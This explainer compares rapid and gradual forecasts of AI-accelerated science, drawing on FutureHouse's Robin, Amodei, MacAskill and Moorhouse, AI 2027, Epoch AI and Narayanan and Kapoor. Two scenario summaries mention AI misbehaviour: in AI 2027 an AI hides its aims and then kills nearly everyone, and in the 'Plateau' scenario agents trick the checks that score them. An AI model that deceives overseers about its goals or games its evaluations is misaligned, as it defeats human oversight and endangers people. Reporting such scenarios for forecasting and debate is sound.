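# Forecasts of AI-driven scientific discovery: why some expect a rapid acceleration and others a gradual one

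## What the forecasts are about

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps scientists search papers, write software and predict the shapes of molecules. Forecasts of AI-driven discovery are about how much sooner cures, materials and explanations will arrive as AI takes on more of the work. They differ widely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. That same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu left AI's effects on the process of science out of his growth estimates because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within a decade. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) compared the two positions in *AI in Science* and concluded that it is too early to tell.

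Most of the argument concerns science-capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work of a research scientist, from choosing a question to interpreting results. The rapid view is that such AI will raise the pace of discovery about tenfold or more within years of its arrival. Its proponents expect abundant expert thinking to lead to better experiments, yield more from each one and remove many of the delays. The gradual view is that discovery will accelerate slowly or unevenly. Some proponents think AI itself will improve step by step, and others think experiments, trials and institutions will determine the pace of discovery however capable AI becomes.

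### One project, from question to treatment

A laboratory science project has roughly seven stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, carrying it out, analysing the data, validating the result (testing whether it holds up) and, if all goes well, putting it to use. Real projects often return to earlier stages. Some stages are desk research, which is work done without touching the physical world: reading, reasoning, coding, simulation, analysis and writing.

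Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, is a useful example because its builders recorded which parts of the work the software did. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues report in *Robin* (2025) that people supplied the question by giving the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin then worked on the hypothesis and the design, both through desk research. Its literature-search programs went through 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. The top-ranked idea concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows waste. A drug that made those cells swallow more might help. For the design, Robin drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs for a laboratory test, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

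Human researchers then tested the top five candidates in the lab. Robin's design called for fragments of light-sensing cells as the waste, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. They left the test cells with a drug for an hour and with the beads for three more, then measured how much the cells had taken up. A compound called Y-27632 worked. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already approved in Japan.

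Analysis is desk research again, and here the paper contains an awkward detail. Robin's data-analysis program found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold. A human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both figures favour the drug, but they are more than a factor of four apart. (Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, models from early 2025 that are now well behind the best.)

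Validation had only begun at that point. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues later added to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that the version published in *Nature* in May 2026 includes tests in primary human retinal cells. Tests on cells in a dish don't show whether a treatment would work in a living eye. The researchers note in a press release, published by Nature Asia as *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that such treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Use, the last stage, would come after those trials.

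Four of the seven stages were desk research: question, hypothesis, design and analysis. The experiment, validation and use have to happen in the physical world. In mathematics, even validation can be done at a desk, because a computer can check a proof. Rodriques and colleagues say the whole effort, from the first idea for Robin to the submitted paper, took two and a half months, which is fast. That time covered five stages and the start of the sixth.

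### How the AI systems are made

Robin is a set of programs built around large language models, and how these models learn explains much about where they help.

A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model text and have it predict the next word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict scientific writing well, a model has to learn much of its content.

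Pretraining leaves two gaps. First, models learn to write fluently more easily than they learn to write accurately. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that putting a different person's name into a true sentence can make it false, even though it reads just as well. Second, pretraining misses knowledge that nobody wrote down. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives the example of coaxing a cell line into growing, which scientists learn through years of practice and failure.

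The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Sometimes the scores reflect human preferences. In mathematics and coding, a computer can assign the scores, because a proof checker or a software test can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This automatic checking lets a model practise on enormous numbers of problems without human marking. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem in written intermediate steps before answering, which has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

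An agent is a model of this sort plus software that lets it act. The model produces a plan, calls a tool, and uses the result to revise the plan. The tool might be a web search, a database, a program the model has just written or, in some laboratories, a robot. This loop can run for a long time without a person stepping in.

Researchers have to run experiments to measure a drug's effect on a living cell. Much of the dispute between the rapid and the gradual view is therefore about how far AI can get with the data available to it, and how many informative experiments laboratories can run in a given time.

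Unlike general agents, specialised models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold are built for a single task. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, having learned from structures that laboratories had already measured. It cannot pick a research question or plan a study. It has been very useful for its one task, and the United Nations panel counts more than 200 million predicted structures and over 3 million researchers who use them. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each prediction is. Google DeepMind says that doing the same for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about when a general agent will be able to run a whole project. Still, agents can use specialised models as tools, so progress in specialised models also helps agents.

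As of December 2026, AI agents do a good deal of routine desk research for scientists who use them. They search the literature, query databases, write analysis code, suggest hypotheses and draft grant proposals, often in minutes where a person would need hours or days. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says they shorten several stages of research at once, even where physical experiments remain the slowest step. In mathematics, AI has gone much further and settled famous open problems. In other fields, people still mostly set the direction, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) says AI is most effective inside research programmes that human scientists design. In some automated laboratories, robots already carry out experiments chosen by software, but these laboratories suit only certain fields and cost a lot to build.

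### Two questions that forecasts run together

The forecasts concern when AI will be able to do a scientist's intellectual work and how much faster discovery will go once it can. Amodei thought sufficiently powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and that it would then bring decades of progress in biology within a few years. Acemoglu's remark doesn't make clear whether he doubts the early arrival or the speedup that would follow.

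A person can easily answer "fast" to the first question and "slow" to the second, as the economist Chad Jones does. In 2024 he explored what would follow if AI pushed economic growth to 10 percent a year. His more recent work, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, is more cautious. He calculates that if machines did all cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only 50 percent, because the remaining tasks would limit it. The 50 percent figure is for national output and does not carry over to laboratories, but the reasoning that very capable AI need not bring explosive growth also applies there. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, takes the same position on biomedical research and says his reasons "have little to do with how good the AI is".

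Agrawal and colleagues are cautious for a different reason. They assume that judgment, which for them includes a sense of context, the weighing of conflicting aims and good guesses about causes, will stay hard for AI for about ten years. This is a doubt about the first question, and someone could share it and still expect discovery to accelerate rapidly once AI acquires judgment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pair of mixed cases for the whole economy, one with rapid progress inside AI laboratories that spreads slowly and one with modest improvements that everyone adopts at once.

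Google DeepMind's essay describes a case that bears on both questions. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade with his team working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the result was published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, one of the company's agents. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched his. This is impressive evidence that AI can do a scientist's thinking, even though Penadés had framed the problem himself. Its implications for speed are less clear. The essay estimates that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, which is plausible. But Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that had not done them would still have had to test the five hypotheses.

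Opinions on one of the two questions have also held up better than opinions on the other. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), one speaker advised against relying on AI to design experiments, but by 2025 the AI system Robin was proposing them. Another speaker said the main bottleneck in drug discovery was validating AI designs with laboratory data. That bottleneck remains, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind wrote that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them was widening in most disciplines.

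The question about speed has also had less careful study. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI complains that almost nobody is working out in enough detail what superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would do in the real world and what would slow it down.

### What counts as faster

Two forecasters can agree on all of this and still be counting different things.

Papers and predictions are the easiest scientific outputs to count, and AI can easily produce many more of them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind model for materials, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that outside researchers had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this is not a failure rate, but it gives an idea of how far prediction can get ahead of laboratory work.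 Papers are an even worse measure of progress because, as Blekhman points out, AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge.

A stricter count includes only validated findings, such as a crystal that someone has made and measured, or a proof that a checker has accepted. Channing and Ghosh would also require a discovery to explain something. They cite a model that predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy but got the underlying forces wrong. How much explanation matters depends on the purpose, since a reliable prediction may be enough for an engineer but not for a physicist.

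The strictest count includes only products in use, meaning medicines that patients take and materials that factories buy. It lags the other counts by years, and many validated findings never lead to such products.

Different measures of scientific progress are easy to confuse. In its summary, the United Nations panel credits automated chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. Later in the same document, the tenfold figure describes data throughput, or how much data the laboratories produce. Ten times as much data might lead to ten times as many useful materials, or only a few more.

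Research on ripasudil has so far produced a paper in *Nature* and a finding that holds in cultured cells, but no approved treatment for macular degeneration. Amodei's forecast covers progress in medicine as well as biology, so at least part of it has to be judged by treatments that reach patients. AlphaFold's 200 million structures are useful, but they count as predictions.

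## The case for rapid discovery

The argument for the rapid view has four premises:

1. AI becomes as good as the best human researchers at the intellectual work of science.
2. Developers can copy such AI and run it fast, so the total amount of research effort grows enormously.
3. More research effort yields more discovery, despite diminishing returns.
4. Experiments keep up, because AI finds substitutes for them, learns more from each one or runs many at once.

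The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the first three were true but the last were false, laboratories would build up a very long backlog of good ideas to test.

Three works from 2024 and 2025 make the case in detail. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, focuses on biology and medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate the effect on technology as a whole. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine a future in which AI first automates AI research and then turns to everything else.

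### Millions of expert researchers

Amodei starts his forecast from the day "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer the way a remote worker does and work for days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people what to do. The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each reading and acting roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and it would easily count as science-capable AI.

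Amodei repeats the definition unchanged in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he was 90 percent confident of reaching that point within ten years. AI already meets one item on his list by proving theorems that nobody had proved before. In laboratory science, people still mostly choose the questions, so the first premise remains open there.

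MacAskill and Moorhouse use trends from early 2025 to estimate how fast the supply of AI researchers would grow. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, a million tokens, or word pieces, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a better model produced the same amount for about four cents. Together, the two trends mean that the number of copies developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

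At first this hardly matters, because 25 times a very small contribution is still small. It matters once AI does as much research as humanity does, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think will probably happen within two decades and could happen within one. From then on, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate instead of the human one.

The price comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because "better" there means a higher score on MMLU, a wide-ranging test for language models, and test scores only roughly indicate research ability. On the other hand, the 25-fold figure assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies of the same model, when building smarter models instead might be worth more.

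The two researchers don't expect these trends to last forever, so they consider a conservative and an aggressive scenario for the decade after AI matches human research effort. In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or by a factor of about ten million over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or by a factor of about a hundred trillion over the decade.

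### A century in a decade

How much of that effort would turn into progress? MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, because people find the easy ones first. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, and they do so more often when more of them work at the same time. A standard formula from the economics of growth captures both:

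growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. They set it at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes research go only about 30 times faster. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They set it at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the growth rate that a given effort produces falls to about a fifth of what it was. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy since 1930.

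When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, as it has in the past, the formula gives technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. A "century" of progress is a hundred years of growth at that rate, which multiplies total factor productivity about 3.5 times. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It is a broad measure of technology, not a count of scientific findings or cures.

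To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Because some effort is duplicated, total effort must jump about 21-fold at the start to raise the pace tenfold. It must then grow by 40 percent a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Together, these increases multiply effort about 620-fold. If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade.

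The conservative scenario supplies ten million-fold. According to the formula, that would be enough for more than 300 years of progress in ten.

So far the calculation treats thinking as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs equipment, physical labour and experiments that must happen in sequence. To allow for these, they raise the requirement tenfold, from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. This conclusion depends on the tenfold adjustment, which is an assumption.

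In a footnote they try a less favorable formula, in which AI first does the work that can be done in parallel and is then increasingly held up by experiments that must be done in sequence. With this formula, a ten million-fold rise in effort lifts technological growth to 19.6 percent a year, about 13 times a baseline of 1.5 percent. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The 13-fold figure is also the pace at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average over the ten years is only about sevenfold, which would still be extraordinary but would produce less than a century's worth of progress.

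They have three replies to the worry about experiments. The first is that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. They say a century of progress could happen even with none in medicine or high-energy particle physics. This is a reasonable point about technology as a whole, but progress in other fields may do little for someone waiting for a cure.

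Their second reply is that abundant AI thinking would make each experiment far more useful. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, hire people to work in them and eventually replace those people with robots.

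The third concerns advantages that human scientists lack. An AI researcher could be an expert in many fields at once, or study a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. It could also reanalyze data that laboratories have already collected. Co-Scientist's answer to José Penadés's superbug problem suggests that existing knowledge can hold answers that nobody has yet put together, though it is much harder to say how often.

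### Why extra AI researchers might be worth more than extra people

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *A golden age of science is coming* (October 2026) that the most able people tend to enter the hardest research fields first, so the average ability of scientists falls when a country trains many more of them. He cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this effect lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53 percent. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number grows, so some of the past decline in research productivity may be a poor guide to what AI would achieve in research.

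MacAskill and Moorhouse had made the same point in a footnote, suggesting that λ might be closer to 1 for AI. This change has a modest effect on their result. With λ at exactly 1, research effort would have to rise about 290-fold, instead of 620-fold, to produce a century of progress in a decade, and their scenarios already involve far larger increases than either.

Smith's other argument concerns what economists call the burden of knowledge. Human scientists train for decades and then spend more years reaching the edge of a field, and by then their ideas may no longer be fresh. AI can absorb the literature quickly and show human scientists where the edge is. If the amount to learn is one reason that ideas have become harder to find, AI would weaken that effect too. This seems the more important of his two arguments because it doesn't depend on having enormous numbers of AI researchers, since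 even one that had absorbed the literature would help.

His argument also doesn't depend on a million agents working together on one problem any better than a few can, which many people doubt. He says they can work on different problems at the same time. Scientific advances also make countries richer, which gives them more to invest.

Smith is less specific about speed than the other writers. He expects an amazing period for science over "the next few decades" and thinks AI may eventually run into diminishing returns. He mentions results from Anthropic's work on drug development and other AI projects, but calls them minor and preliminary.

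### Getting past slow experiments in biology

Amodei examines the physical side of research at greater length. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

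The answer depends on what else the task requires, and Amodei lists five possible limits. Experiments can be slow, because intelligence doesn't make cells and animals grow faster and many experiments build on earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. (Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is more optimistic. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI will help bring about "the discovery of all of physics".) Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power lets researchers predict their behaviour only slightly further ahead. Laws, ethics and people's habits also restrict what researchers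 can do. The fifth limit is physical law.

Some of these limits loosen with time. AI might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. He rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

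Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are speed, data and complexity. An experiment on cells can take days or weeks, one on animals months and one on people years. Biologists have large amounts of data, but much of it is hard to interpret. Amodei, who once worked on methods for measuring proteins in bulk, notes that such measurements don't show which types of cell the proteins were in, where in the cell they were, or what stage of its cycle the cell had reached.

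Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does, a small part of which Robin did. It would invent new methods of measurement, design experiments and run them, either by controlling robots or by directing people as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He thinks many biologists consider only data analysis when they conclude that AI can analyse their data better but can't give them better data.

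Amodei's case for a tenfold speedup rests on a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biology sees roughly one a year, and that together they drive more than half of its progress. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, advanced microscopes, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire. Many of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. A better tool raises experimental throughput (the useful information that experiments yield per unit of time) in every laboratory that adopts it. More thinking could therefore lead to faster experiments, even though cells still grow at their usual speed.

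Google DeepMind's head of science describes a similar strategy in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), which is to aim AI at "root node" bottlenecks, such as predicting protein shapes.

Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent limits the rate of major discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, he says, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects have often been small and short of money, so large budgets can't be the whole explanation. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.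 He suspects that hundreds more could be made if someone made the right connections.

These are good reasons to think that more talent would help, but they are weaker support for a factor of ten, because Amodei's examples are ideas that turned out to work. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many curious findings about bacteria. A cleverer scientist might have picked it out at once, or might have come up with a hundred equally promising ideas and needed a laboratory to find the right one. It's also possible that some researchers make several major discoveries because the first one brought them money and staff.

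Still, Amodei puts a limit on the speedup. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and he is "very skeptical" that 100 years could fit into one. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which would average at least 100 years of progress per year. These views are consistent because experiments take time, and a project needs several rounds of them to learn what nobody could work out by logic. In the first year most projects would still be in their early rounds, however many were running, but later a very large number could finish close together.

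Amodei also lists what a compressed century might bring, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan. He offers these as guesses, without a rigorous method. He notes that even if scientists found a way to double lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know by then that it worked. But he thinks very effective drugs could get through clinical trials far faster than most drugs do now.

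### AI research first, then everything else

In *AI 2027*, the speedup begins inside a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. By March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI system that writes code better than the company's best engineers. In August, it gets a system that outperforms people at all the intellectual work of AI research. That system designs its successors, and the company has superintelligence by December, before medicine and industry change.

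In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones with few regulations during 2028, where AI plans new factories and laboratories. At first it relies on construction workers, giving them detailed instructions through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Existing factories switch to making robots, much as car factories switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War, and the robots help build better factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. New medicines arrive weekly, though approval is still slow. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases. In this version, the AI has been hiding its aims, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. In an alternative ending, people slow down and stay in control.

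The scenario makes the large assumption that the superintelligence, trained mainly for AI research, can learn other fields "from easily available materials" until it surpasses the top human experts. This is plausible for fields where most of the important knowledge is written down, but more doubtful for laboratory biology, which depends on unwritten know-how.

The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues assumes that enough laboratories appear quickly once AI directs the construction. To estimate how fast the robot economy could grow, they point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison helps estimate how fast factories could multiply, but not how many rounds of experiments a cure for Alzheimer's disease would take. The story mentions cures without describing the experiments behind them. More robots could run more experiments in parallel,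 but each experiment on living tissue would still take time.

Experiments matter more in the early part of the story. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI coder, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but this makes progress in AI methods only four times as fast. By September it has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher that is better than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Progress is then 50 times as fast, limited mainly by the computing power available for experiments. These experiments are computer programs, which OpenBrain can start at any hour and repeat exactly. If even they hold back a workforce of that size, experiments on cells and animals could hold one back much more.

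In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for these developments when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the AI coder, for example, was 2030. They have since revised their dates. However, they call the pace of progress in their scenario roughly their median guess. AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at everything during 2027, though they think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

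### Where the forecasters differ

Their biggest disagreement is over AI that improves AI. Everything in *AI 2027* after the first few months depends on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that it would make AI progress accelerate, and their conservative scenario doesn't assume it. Amodei thinks it will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine. He expects that AI will keep getting smarter quickly and that other limits on research will then set the pace in most sciences.

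They also expect industry to change at different points. In *AI 2027*, mass production of robots begins within about a year of superintelligence, and the cures come afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster invention to improve robots first. They think industry will grow relatively gradually at the start because people have to help build the early machines. Amodei's forecast for biology doesn't require an industrial boom, because human staff and existing laboratory robots could carry out the AI's experiments, at least to begin with.

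Each forecast depends most on a different premise. Amodei's depends on premise 4, that experiments can keep up, because he grants that no amount of intelligence removes the need for them. If new tools need as many slow rounds of testing as new drugs do, his tenfold speedup would shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on premise 3, that more effort yields more discovery. Their supply of AI researchers could be a thousand times smaller and still pass their threshold, but a less favourable formula for turning effort into progress is enough to put the century of progress they forecast in doubt.

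Smith relies mainly on premise 2, since he argues that AI removes the old limit on the number of capable researchers. *AI 2027* depends most on a demanding version of premise 1, in which the AI must become better than every scientist in every field within months of mastering AI research, mostly by studying what people already know.

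## The case for gradual discovery

Three independent arguments support the gradual view. The first is that AI's abilities grow along measurable trends, so AI capable of doing science will arrive in steps. The second is that institutions take a long time to absorb new tools, however good they are. The third is that intelligence can't replace contact with the physical world.

The three arguments for gradual discovery bear on different parts of the case for rapid discovery. The argument from trends concerns how soon AI will match the best researchers. The argument from institutions casts doubt on whether more research effort yields more discovery, and it adds a delay between having a tool and using it well. The argument from experiments is that AI will generate hypotheses much faster than they can be tested.

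### Extending the trend lines

The argument from trends rests on three assumptions: computing power drives progress in AI, it will keep growing at about its recent rate, and once AI has begun to improve at a task, more computing power brings further improvement at a fairly predictable pace. If these hold, forecasters can extrapolate the trends to predict steadily better research tools, but not the date when an artificial scientist will appear.

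Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this method to science in *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Since 2010, developers had increased the computing power used to train the largest models four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, so Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times as much computing power as the leading models of 2025. It found no compelling reason to think that shortages of money, data, chips or electricity would stop this growth before 2030.

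To get from computing power to abilities, Epoch AI used benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. It fitted a curve to the best models' scores over time and extended it towards full marks. On this basis, it expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about eight hours each, in 2027. It thought AI might also solve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in 2027. It expected open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology to take until about 2030, though that date was very uncertain.

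Benchmark scores can be extrapolated only once they have started to rise, so the method doesn't work for tasks that have no benchmark or on which models still score no better than chance. For this reason, Epoch AI says it can't predict when AI will be able to do every kind of intellectual work. Scores are also only loosely related to computing power. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, training computation accounts for a little less than half of the variation in scores between models.

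Epoch AI forecasts that by 2030 AI assistants will raise productivity in desk research by at least 10 to 20 percent. Benchmark results don't show how much faster a scientist would work, so Epoch AI based this figure on randomised trials of Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It also cites a review of seven studies of AI in software work. Six found gains of 20 to 70 percent in speed or output, but the seventh, which arguably used the most thorough methods, found a 20 percent slowdown.

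These trials are an uncertain guide to science in 2030. AI may be able to take over less of a theoretical biologist's work than of a programmer's, and the AI of 2030 should be far better than the Copilot of 2023. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems and offers the range as a minimum. But its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives the same range as a plain prediction, so a reader can easily mistake the minimum for a best guess.

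Epoch AI is more confident about the order in which things will happen than about the size of the gain. It expects digital research to advance proportionally more than anything physical by 2030. It rated how serious several obstacles to using AI would be in each field, and found that the cost of running the AI was unlikely to be a problem in any of them. The other ratings varied much more:

| Field | Reliability | Fitting into existing work | Specialist data |
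|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Manageable | Manageable | Manageable |
| Mathematics | Probably manageable | Unclear | Probably manageable |
| Desk research in biology | Possible obstacle | Probably manageable | Probably manageable |
| Predicting how molecules behave | Likely obstacle | Manageable | Likely obstacle |
| Weather prediction | Unclear | Manageable | Probably manageable |

Predicting molecules can be done on a computer, but it gets the worst ratings because errors are hard to spot without an experiment and the data for training better models has to come from laboratories. Epoch AI therefore expects much new software, mathematics and early-stage biology by 2030, but hardly any approved drugs that AI helped develop.

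It also argues that developers are unlikely to concentrate on research. Formal research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity in recent decades, so automating ordinary work across the economy may pay better in the short run.

Trends can also flatten. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios written in 2025, two of them gradual. In "Plateau", developers use up the good text on the internet and find no substitute. Their agents learn to trick the automatic checks that score them, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. In "Big AI", agents keep improving but still need supervision. They make AI research about 50 percent faster than the systems of 2024 did, and by late 2027 they can handle projects that last several hours. In one of the two endings, they still can't come up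 with promising hypotheses in 2028.

To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the researchers threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest and asked about 20 experts for comments. They decided not to assign probabilities, so the scenarios illustrate how progress could stay gradual but are not evidence that it will. Some of the details already look too pessimistic, since Robin was proposing useful hypotheses in 2025 and AI settled famous problems in mathematics in 2026.

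Supporters of the rapid view can reply that human researchers produced the past trend, and that AI that does AI research would break it. Progress accelerates this way in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI acknowledges that rapid automation of AI research is difficult to rule out and is an important way its forecasts could prove too slow.

The forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI would prove substantial theorems on its own before 2030, and AI was doing so in 2026. The trials behind the 10 to 20 percent figure measured people who used an assistant to write code, whereas agents can now do whole jobs. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, who generally expect AI's effects to be slow, discussed the project in the newsletter *AI as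 Normal Technology*. They were unimpressed by parts of it, since the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google hadn't released the code. Still, they counted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

The 10 to 20 percent minimum is therefore now of little use for judging desk research. The broader idea that AI improves along trends has held up better, but it doesn't imply slow progress, since a thousandfold increase in five years is also a trend. The surprises have come mostly in software and mathematics, where Epoch AI saw the fewest obstacles, so they are weaker evidence that AI will exceed the forecasts for biology.

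### From a new method to everyday use

The argument from institutions would hold even if AI progress sped up. Its premises are that people benefit from a technology only once they use it, that building products and changing organisations takes time, and that better AI does little to shorten that time because the delays have other causes.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They split AI progress into separate processes. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as the AI code editor that Narayanan uses as an example in his slides on the paper. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion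 is the wider social process through which use grows, often with changes to organisations, laws and habits.

An invention can improve quickly but spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Such mistakes are hard to find in complex models, and they are one reason hospitals, courts and insurers often stick with simple statistical methods that are decades old.

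Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who switched to it gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so industries had to find out by trying.

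Because the delays lie outside the AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast the methods improve. In their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. The argument can instead be tested with evidence about how people use AI. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

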